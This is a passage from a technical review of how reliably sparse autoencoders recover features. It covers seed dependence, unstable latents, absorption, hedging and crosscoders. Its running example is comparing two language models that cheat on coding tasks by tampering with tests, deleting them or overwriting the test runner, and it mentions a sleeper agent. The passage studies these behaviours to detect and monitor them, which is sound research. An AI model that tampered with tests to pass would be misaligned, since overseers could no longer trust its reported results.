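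A researcher who compares two models with Gemma Scope-style dictionaries could therefore find a match rate above the 42% ceiling, which was measured between dictionaries trained with different seeds. Retraining with the same seed would not give a better ceiling, because the same model, text and starting weights would produce the same dictionary and a match rate of 100%. For the match rate to be comparable with the ceiling, the two models' dictionaries need different seeds.

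The order of the training text matters in a similar way. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov et al., and Lim et al. all kept it fixed, which Lim et al. expect made their own dictionaries easier to match. If a comparison between two models uses dictionaries trained on text in different orders, the retraining used to set the comparison's ceiling should also change the order.

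## Why learned features fail to recur, and what does recur

Retraining a dictionary shows which latents recur, but not why the others don't. For the researcher with the two cheaters, the cause determines what to do next. If training stops at a different, poor solution in each run, better optimization helps. If the feature is too rare for any run to learn reliably, more text helps. If several sets of directions describe the same region of activation space equally well, neither better optimization nor more text will help.

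### Many places for training to stop

Training changes an autoencoder's weights in small steps that lower the loss, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change raises the loss even though a very different dictionary would lower it. Suppose one latent starts halfway between a feature for test files and a feature for configuration files. It may end up covering both, because moving it toward one makes the other harder to reconstruct unless a second latent moves toward the other at the same time. In another run, two latents may start in better positions and each learn one feature.

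Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to local optima, although they say one might have expected different optima to share more latents. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) supports the local-optima explanation with theory. It shows in a simplified setting that a related model, which adds random noise to its latents, smooths away some of the poor optima in the usual loss.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried to make training runs with different seeds learn the same features. They generated artificial activations from 4,096 known directions. Ordinary TopK dictionaries trained on these activations had an average matched cosine of only 0.61 between seeds. The cosine rose to 0.999 when they allowed negative strengths, penalized overlap between latents that are likely to fire together, and let the encoder refine its choice of active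 latents over several steps.

On real activations from Pythia 160M, the same changes gave the lowest reconstruction error of any version Nelson and colleagues tried, but the runs agreed slightly less than ordinary ones (0.80 versus 0.81). The researchers infer that optimization is the main remaining obstacle. It is also possible that real activations lack the clean structure of the artificial ones, in which case even perfect optimization would leave several dictionaries equally good.

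### Features too rare to learn

An autoencoder learns about a feature only from the tokens where the feature is present. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average correction to the decoder vector is proportional to how often the feature is active. If a feature for tampering with tests is active on one token in a million and a feature for dates on one in a thousand, the same error in the decoder vector produces an average correction 1,000 times smaller for the tampering feature.

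Rare features also lose out when latents are scarce. Song and colleagues built an artificial data set with ten groups of 80 features. The groups followed Zipf's law, so the tenth was a tenth as common as the first. They trained dictionaries of only 80 latents on it and found that the number of latents going to group $i$ was roughly

$$D_i = 80 \cdot \frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

where $p_i$ is the group's frequency. By this formula, the most common group gets about 38 latents and the rarest gets one or two, although both contain 80 features. Every run has to leave out nearly all of the rarest group, and different runs can leave out different parts of it.

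Sometimes a rare feature gets no latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs in which very few birds have purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed a bird with purple underparts, which the paper attributes to too few training examples.

Above a certain frequency, though, how often a latent fires is a poor predictor of whether it will recur. Lim and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among latents that fired at least 76 times per million tokens, frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia-70m and about 0.49 on GPT-2. The two rarest groups in Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, with average cosines of 0.51 and 0.74,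 fall below that cutoff, so their evidence that very rare latents are unreliable is compatible with Lim and colleagues' results.

### One region, several sets of axes

Two dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space without having a single latent in common. Suppose the region has three dimensions. The first dictionary learns the coordinate axes, $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The second learns

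$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

These vectors also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between one of them and a coordinate axis is the vector's entry for that axis, which is either 0.67 or −0.33. With a threshold of 0.7, a researcher would report that no latent recurs.

Yet both dictionaries cover the whole region. For example, the first dictionary reconstructs the activation $(2,5,2)$ with strengths 2, 5 and 2, while the second uses strengths 4, 1 and 4, because $4u_1 + u_2 + 4u_3 = (2,5,2)$. Both reconstructions are exact and use three latents, and the strengths add up to 9 in each. Reconstruction error, L0 and an L1 penalty don't distinguish between the dictionaries, so the random starting weights determine which one training produces.

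Sparsity can favor one dictionary over the other if features sometimes occur alone. For the activation $(3,0,0)$, the first dictionary needs one latent, while the second would need strengths of 2, 2 and −1, and ReLU does not allow negative strengths. With enough activations of this kind, training would favor the coordinate axes. The ambiguity remains when the features in a region nearly always occur together, or when the region represents something that varies continuously rather than separate features. Nelson and colleagues' proof that two dictionaries will agree therefore assumes, among other things, that no two latents always fire together.

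Cheating might involve a region of this kind. If a model has features for failing tests, unsuccessful honest fixes and an editable test file, they may occur together in almost every relevant transcript. One dictionary might then have a clear "tampering with tests" latent, while another spreads the same information over three latents with less obvious descriptions.

### Unstable latents in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 GPT-2 dictionaries, which provide the best evidence that something like this happens in a real model. They call a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

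Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the unstable latents at least occupy the same part of activation space in every run. They used effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors fills. It is 3 for three vectors at right angles and 1 for three copies of the same vector. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as for the set they came from. A classifier trained to identify unstable decoder vectors in one dictionary also worked almost equally well on another.

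A region with an effective rank of 450 spans more than half of the space's dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of an unrelated vector's squared length, so high overlap between two such regions is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier is better evidence because it shows that decoder vectors in some directions are consistently more likely to be unstable.

To test whether shared dimensions are enough to cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial data set with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but latents in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

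The 20 features in the plane were real, since the researchers had put them there. A latent's failure to recur therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a definite feature. Gerasimov and colleagues even recovered some of the 20 by subtracting the other features from each activation and clustering what was left, although they had to know in advance how many to look for. They show with artificial data that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but they don't claim that it produces all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

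### Whether unstable latents matter for rare misbehavior

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents affect the model by setting a random selection of stable latents to zero and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable latents' lower frequency. Removing the unstable latents made little difference to how well the dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Removing the stable latents did much more damage.

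Descriptions of the latents suggest why. Among latents with good automatic descriptions, the description mentioned a substring, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones. Stable latents more often tracked phrases, such as "so as to", or groups of words with related meanings.

But the experiment measured averages over ordinary web text, and rare misbehavior hardly affects such averages. If a tampering latent fires on one token in a million, and removing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 5, a large increase, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. The latent would appear unimportant in the experiment even if the model could not cheat without it. And if most unstable latents track fragments of words, one that matters could easily go unnoticed in a random selection.

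Unstable latents have a small effect because they fire rarely and, when they do fire, reach high strengths less often than stable ones. They still aren't safe to ignore if, as Kassem and colleagues argue, small and rare changes in activations can greatly alter behavior.

A better experiment would use transcripts in which the trained cheater tampers with tests. The researcher would set the unstable latents active in those transcripts to zero together and count how often the model still tampers. Zeroing them one at a time could miss their effect, because if several latents divide up one region, each carries only part of the information. For example, removing a single latent did not stop the behavior of the sleeper agent described earlier.

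### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Lim and colleagues tried to identify stable latents with less compute than retraining requires. From one run, they computed six statistics for each latent: its frequency, its average strength when active, its contribution to the reconstruction, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and its crowding, which is the average cosine between its decoder vector and the ten nearest ones in the same dictionary. A simple classifier using all six predicted stability on Pythia-70m with an AUROC of 0.869. Crowding alone scored 0.816, the highest of any single statistic.

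The classifier's task was somewhat easier than a researcher's would be, because Lim and colleagues compared each dictionary with two others and left out latents that recurred in only one of them. Its score therefore applies to the clear cases. The method carries over to other models. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m scored 0.82 on the larger Pythia-410m, compared with 0.83 for one trained on Pythia-410m's own latents. It scored 0.41 on GPT-2, worse than chance, but 0.77 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range.

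The prediction was weakest, at 0.71, in the dictionaries with 256 active latents per token, where hardly any latents recurred. Loosening the matching threshold to suit these dictionaries did not close the gap with the sparser ones. One likely reason is that sparsity at this setting hardly limits which combinations of latents can produce a given activation. Once $2k$ exceeds the number of dimensions, an activation may come from more than one combination of $k$ latents, whatever the dictionary. Pythia-70m's activations have 512 dimensions, so $k = 256$ is exactly at the limit.

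Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but could pick different directions in a crowded region. Crowded latents might only appear to recur, since another dictionary is likely to have some vector close enough to pass the threshold. To check this, they compared when matched latents fire, and the results indicated that the crowded latents' matches were real. The median correlation between the activation strengths of matched latents was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of stable latents, compared with 0.87 in the least crowded tenth.

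Lim and colleagues see this as evidence against the shared-subspace account. It does rule out the idea that crowded latents match only by accident, but the account is mainly about latents that fail to recur, and the test examined only those that did. Latents can also be ambiguous without being crowded. In the three-axis example, the vectors within each dictionary are at right angles, so they are not crowded, yet none of them recurs. The finding is harder to reconcile with Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, where 20 features squeezed into a plane should produce latents that are both crowded and unstable. If that were the usual cause of instability in Pythia, crowded latents should recur less often, not more.

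A more direct test would be to check whether several latents in the second dictionary together predict the strength of an unstable latent in the first. In the three-axis example, the strength on the first coordinate axis is exactly $(2s_1 + 2s_2 - s_3)/3$, where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the strengths in the second dictionary. If the second dictionary had missed the feature because it was too rare, no small group of its latents should predict the feature's strength this well.

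Latents with similar decoder vectors in two dictionaries can still activate on different tokens. In ordinary TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M with 40 active latents per token, Nelson and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched latents, but on a typical token only about 23 of the 40 active latents in one dictionary had an active counterpart in the other. The 23-of-40 figure covers the whole dictionary, whereas Lim and colleagues' high correlations come only from latents that recurred in every run. A researcher who finds a match for the "tampering with tests" latent should therefore check that both latents fire on the same transcripts.

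### What the remedies cost

Pooling combines the results of several runs into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from separately trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each latent recurred. They initialized a new dictionary of the usual size with the most reliable latents, then trained it briefly. The result reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary, had far fewer unstable latents, and performed similarly on standard benchmarks. The main drawback is that pooling requires several full training runs, though pools from as few as four dictionaries supplied mostly reliable latents.

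The selection step is a problem for rare misbehavior because it would probably exclude a tampering latent that appears in one run out of ten. The researcher should search the full pool before discarding anything. Some instability also returned during the final training, when some latents drifted toward directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this drift as a sign that such directions are useful for reconstruction.

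*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. In practice, they average 32,000 cluster centers, which they compute beforehand and keep fixed. On the vision model DINOv2, this raised the average matched cosine between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance hardly changed (89.3% compared with 89.5%).

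Some of that agreement may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' code outline, every decoder vector starts at one of the cluster centers, in a fixed order, so runs with the same centers begin with the same dictionary. As with Gemma Scope, this would make the results look more alike. The latents within a dictionary were also much more similar to one another than in a TopK dictionary. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, and when Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they could not get competitive reconstructions. Clustering may also work poorly for rare behavior, since a few unusual activations are unlikely to get a center of their own.

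*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on the squared size of the weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. With 40 active per token, about 1,700 of 16,384 survived. The number of recurring latents therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized dictionary with an ordinary one of that size.

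Steering with the surviving latents succeeded in 13% of attempts, compared with 6% without the penalty. This excludes latents without a valid description, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalized dictionary. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the success rate to 8%.

A different sparsity rule can reduce the share of unstable latents with little loss of sparsity. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a JumpReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK. The JumpReLU dictionary used more latents per token, 93 instead of 80.

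More training text mainly helps with rare features. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With BatchTopK, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference by 25 million, so good reconstruction does not mean the latents have settled. The study varies the amount of text rather than the seed, so it doesn't measure how much two fully trained dictionaries would agree.

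Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of text become identical as both amounts grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution, which rules out local optima, and that there is only one such solution apart from the order of the latents, which rules out equally good bases. In GPT-2, some instability remained after 10 billion tokens, as the previous section described, so more text alone is not enough to remove it.

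For a rare behavior, which text the autoencoder is trained on probably matters more than how much. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized autoencoders for rare concepts that ordinary ones miss. The researcher could do something similar by adding many coding transcripts that contain tampering to the training text. If this made tampering a thousand times more common, the average correction to its decoder vector would also be a thousand times larger. The dictionaries for both cheaters, and the retraining used as a ceiling, would need the same mixture of text.

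### When to compare subspaces instead of latents

If several dictionaries divide up the same region differently, a researcher can compare the regions themselves. Song and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the open problems for the field, but Gerasimov and colleagues' measure is a reasonable start. Let the columns of $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the selected decoder vectors from two dictionaries. The researcher finds the $r$ main directions of $X_A$ and projects $X_B$ onto the subspace they span. If $P_A$ is that projection, the share captured is

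$$\frac{\|P_A X_B\|^2}{\|X_B\|^2}$$

where the squared length of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. In the three-axis example, the share is 1 for $r = 3$, even though comparing individual latents finds no match.

The measure is informative only when $r$ is small compared with the number of dimensions $d$, because a random subspace captures a share of about $r/d$. In 768 dimensions, that share is 1.3% for 10 directions and 59% for 450. Comparing two whole dictionaries this way is useless, since each has thousands of latents and is likely to span the entire space. The researcher has to select a small group first, such as the latents that activate most strongly just before a model edits a test file.

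Researchers can decide whether to compare latents or subspaces by retraining the dictionary several times on the trained cheater. If the "tampering with tests" latent recurs in most runs, they should compare latents, because a single direction with a tested description supports a more specific claim. If the latent rarely recurs but the subspace of the tampering-related group does, they should compare subspaces. If neither recurs, failing to find a match in the found cheater is uninformative, and they need a better dictionary or a different method.

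Suppose the tampering subspace from one run captures 80% of the corresponding group of latents in another run on the same model. Suppose it also captures 75% of the found cheater's group, but only 10% of an equally large group unrelated to cheating. That would mean the two cheaters represent something related to tampering in nearly the same region. If it captured only 12% of the found cheater's group, the regions would be different. The comparison works only if both cheaters were fine-tuned from the same base model, because models from different families don't share axes.

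A match between subspaces is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a match between well-understood latents. One model might use the matched subspace to represent that the tests are failing, and the other to represent that it can edit them. To test whether the subspace plays the same role in both, a researcher can remove it from each model's activations and count how often the model still tampers with the tests.

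## How dictionary size and sparsity level change the learned features

The comparisons so far mostly used dictionaries with the same number of latents and the same L0. Researchers choose both settings, and each affects which latents a dictionary learns. This effect is separate from the lower seed overlap in larger dictionaries. If the dictionary for the trained cheater has 16,000 latents and the one for the found cheater has 65,000, some of the differences between them come from dictionary size rather than from the models.

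### Splitting and absorption in large dictionaries

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a Gemma Scope dictionary had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful.

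Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general latent does not fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words starting with L might fire on "lemon" and "ladder" but not on "lion", because a separate "lion" latent also encodes the first letter.

Training for sparsity favors folding a general feature into a more specific one. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $c$ the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "lion" always starts with L, so its activation is $p + c$. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs this with two latents, at a total strength of 2. If the "lion" latent instead has the decoder vector $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation at a strength of about 1.41 while the general latent stays off. Both reconstructions are exact,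 but the second has a lower L0 and a lower L1 penalty.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so contributed about as much of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. This effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's decoder vector before setting it to zero.

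Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Absorption rate* is the share of tokens whose first letter a probe identifies correctly but for which no letter latent fires and one other latent represents the letter instead. The highest averages were about 0.35, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). This measure misses cases where the letter latent fires weakly or several other latents represent the letter together. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, revised it to include them. Both versions require a labeled concept, so they can't find gaps in a latent for a behavior nobody has thought to look for.

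### Hedging in small dictionaries

When a dictionary is too small to represent two correlated features with separate latents, one latent represents mainly the first feature with some of the second mixed in. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

The simplest case has two features and one latent. The first feature is present in 25% of activations, and the second is present in a fifth of those and nowhere else. If the latent represents only the first feature, the average squared error is 0.05, because the reconstruction misses the second feature. If the latent also includes about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, the error falls to about 0.038. The trained latent had this mixture. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent instead included a negative amount of the second feature.

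| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Condition | One feature occurs only together with another | The features are correlated |
| Effect on the general latent | It stops firing in some cases, but its decoder vector stays correct | Its encoder and decoder vectors both contain part of another feature |
| More latents | Makes it worse | Reduces it |

To measure hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. They then added 64 latents to each and kept training, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents contained pieces of features that the new latents represent, the old decoder vectors should shift along the new ones. At every size, they shifted more along the new vectors than along random directions, and the shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or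 fewer. In one test with a single added latent, the new latent represented links to style sheets in web pages. The largest shift was in the old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages mainly use for such links.

### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if its L0, the number of latents active at once, is too low. For *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 present at a time on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, but with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features. The mixed dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to five active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training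 moves away from it.

At an L0 of 18 (an average of 18 active latents per input), some latents mixed features, but many stayed intact. A dictionary that started with too many active latents recovered when L0 was lowered to 11, but one that started with too few never fully recovered.

Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between a dictionary's decoder vectors, since latents that mix the same features have more similar decoder vectors. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents also predicted labeled concepts best near that value. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

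The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. The curve had a broad minimum in one of the models, and the researchers trust the measure more for ruling out low values than for choosing a good one. The best setting also seems to differ between features. In *A is for Absorption*, first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

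These results make the high agreement between seeds that Song and colleagues reported harder to interpret, because their dictionaries had only 20 latents active per token. If a low L0 pushes every run toward the same mixtures, a latent can recur reliably and still be wrong. It is unknown whether 20 is too low for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model than Gemma, and a high recurrence rate is not enough to determine this.

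### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary could be large enough to list all of a model's basic features. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

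A novel latent lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error when added to it, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. A reconstruction latent raises the error because it duplicates information already there, so it has to replace its counterparts instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were sorted by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary, and those below 0.7 counted as novel. This cutoff predicted the effect on the error fairly well, but it had to be lowered to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

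Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart. Doubling the size from 768 to 1,536 latents lowered the match rate to 57%, although both dictionaries described the same model. The other 657 latents in the larger dictionary (43%) were novel, and adding them to the smaller one cut its error by almost 10%. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

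Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, as splitting would. But some of these latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that larger dictionaries also combine features. For example, with three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six latents, with two active at a time. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time.

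To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of another dictionary. It used 2,304 latents to describe a dictionary of 49,152, with about four for each decoder vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary similar in size to the meta-SAE.

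This is good evidence that the latents in a large dictionary aren't basic units, but weaker evidence that the parts the meta-SAE splits them into are basic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and it is itself a sparse dictionary whose size someone had to choose.

### What nested dictionaries fix

A Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

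$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. In the largest experiment, $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. If the "starts with L" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "lion" latent comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "lion" without the "lion" latent. Its reconstruction error would rise if the "starts with L" latent did not activate on "lion".

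On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It also needed one latent per first letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

However, the inner dictionaries hedge more because they are small. Chanin and colleagues reduced the hedging by giving each inner dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This improved several benchmark scores, but the researchers don't expect one weighting to suit every feature.

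Tests with known features give conflicting results for Matryoshka dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 features, partly arranged in hierarchies, and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features better than the other four types they tried. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark and ranked Matryoshka last of four, with an average best cosine to the true features of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. The studies differ in how they score recovery and in at least some of their L0 values, so Matryoshka's advantage may depend on the settings.

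*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity rules that treat each input separately. It adds a training penalty that encourages consistency across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

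### False differences between the two cheaters

Suppose the trained cheater and the found cheater were fine-tuned from the same base model and represent tampering with tests in exactly the same way. The researcher trains a small dictionary on the trained cheater and a large one on the found cheater. The small dictionary has one tampering latent, with decoder vector $g$, while the large one has four, for changing expected values, deleting tests, skipping tests and overwriting the test runner.

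Each of the four decoder vectors is the sum of $g$ and a specific part orthogonal to $g$. If the specific part is 1.2 times as long as $g$, each vector's cosine similarity with the general latent is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.44}$, or about 0.64. This is below the matching threshold of 0.7, so the researcher finds no match and reports that the found cheater lacks the mechanism.

Comparing the latents' activation strengths doesn't solve this. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues consider a general latent that splits into pieces that fire on separate inputs. They calculate that the similarity between its activation strengths and those of one piece is the square root of that piece's share of the general latent's total squared strength. With four equal pieces, the similarity is only 0.5 for each. The researcher would have to compare the general latent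 with the summed strengths of all four pieces, which would follow it closely.

Absorption produces a different pattern. Suppose the found cheater's dictionary is sparser, and its tampering latent doesn't activate when the model deletes a test because a "deleting tests" latent activates instead. The two tampering latents' decoder vectors still match, since absorption leaves the general tampering latent's vector unchanged. But if the found cheater mostly cheats by deleting tests, its tampering latent will be inactive in most of the transcripts where it cheats. Setting that latent to zero won't stop the deletions either, because the "deleting tests" latent still supplies the tampering direction. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the found cheater has the feature but doesn't use it to cheat.

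Different L0 values can have a similar effect without any splitting. The tampering latent in the sparser dictionary may include parts of features that tend to accompany tampering, such as failing tests and long debugging sessions, while the one in the denser dictionary may not. The two decoder vectors then point in different directions even though the models represent tampering the same way.

### False matches from coarse latents

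Suppose the models cheat for different reasons. The trained cheater tampers when it detects that a test determines its score, as in its fine-tuning examples, while the found cheater tampers after repeated failures. A small dictionary may have only one latent for all situations that lead to tampering. That latent fires before cheating in both models, and its decoder vectors for the two models match, so the researcher reports a shared mechanism.

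A strong sparsity penalty can merge features in this way even when the dictionary has room for them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive when it pays to replace $k$ related features, all present at once, with one shared latent. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent. A shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus the error from leaving out what is specific to each feature, which is $k\alpha^2$ if each specific part has length $\alpha$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

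$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In artificial data, the switch came within 15% of this value in all 30 settings tested. For two features, the boundary is $2\alpha^2$, so the penalty merges features most easily when they differ only slightly. If many transcripts show both recognition of a scored test and a reaction to failure, and the directions for these two features mostly overlap, one latent may represent both. The formula gives no finite boundary for $k = 1$, so the penalty wouldn't merge features that always occur separately, though a shortage of latents still could.

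A larger dictionary may learn a separate feature for each of the two reasons, but the matching rule can still treat those features as the same. Suppose their decoder vectors share a part $g$, and each also has its own part, half as long as $g$ and orthogonal to both $g$ and the other vector's own part. The cosine between the two vectors is then $1/(1 + 0.25)$, or 0.8, which passes the usual threshold. The researcher could subtract $g$ from both vectors before comparing them, since the remainders have a cosine of 0.

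A partial match between latents can also look complete when measured in only one direction. Suvorikova and colleagues compared latents in two dictionaries for a very small model trained on children's stories. Two latents fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method assigned 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but that accounted for only 55% of the second latent's activity. They warn that such overlap doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model's output.

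### Whether the purpose can fix the level of detail

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for everything, so researchers should choose the size that suits their task. In their tests, the size at which a single latent best predicted a labeled concept varied between data sets. Their conclusion is a reasonable reply to the worry about splitting, since one "tampering with tests" latent and four latents for different ways of tampering can both be accurate.

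A coarse latent is enough for a monitor that flags tampering, provided that it fires on the known cheater's tampering and rarely on honest edits. The researcher can check this on labeled transcripts, and it doesn't matter whether the models tamper for the same reason.

Choosing a dictionary size to suit the purpose works less well for a claim that the two models share a mechanism. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a remedy developed on the trained cheater will work on the found one. The distinction between scored tests and repeated failures is essential if the remedy teaches the model to ignore whether a test affects its score, but irrelevant if the remedy blocks all edits to test files. The purpose determines the level of detail, but the researcher may not know which distinctions matter until after trying the remedy on both models. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods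 don't identify the right size for a given task.

Absorption and hedging are errors at any level of detail. "Starts with L, except lion" is a wrong description of what the model represents, not a coarser or finer version of "starts with L". Similarly, a tampering latent that misses deleted tests is wrong whether it is used for a monitor or a remedy.

A researcher who can choose the dictionary size can also try several sizes and report only the one that produced a match. To prevent this, the researcher can fix the size and L0 before comparing the two cheating models, use the same settings for both, and then repeat the comparison with a smaller and a larger dictionary. If the match holds only in the small dictionary, the researcher can claim only that both models represent something about tampering. A stronger claim would require showing that the more specific latents also match and that removing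 them reduces tampering in both models.

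## How a sparsity penalty invents features that belong to one model

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so dictionary size and L0 can't differ between them. But the sparsity penalty still affects whether a latent is classified as shared or exclusive to one model. The first crosscoders, on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2 2B, used an L1 penalty, and their latents fell into three distinct clusters, one shared and one exclusive to each model. Minder and colleagues found that most of the latents in Gemma's cluster for the chat model represent features that the base model also has. They attribute this to two effects of the penalty. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a latent's decoder vector for one model even though the feature is present there. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into separate latents for the two models.

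### Complete Shrinkage

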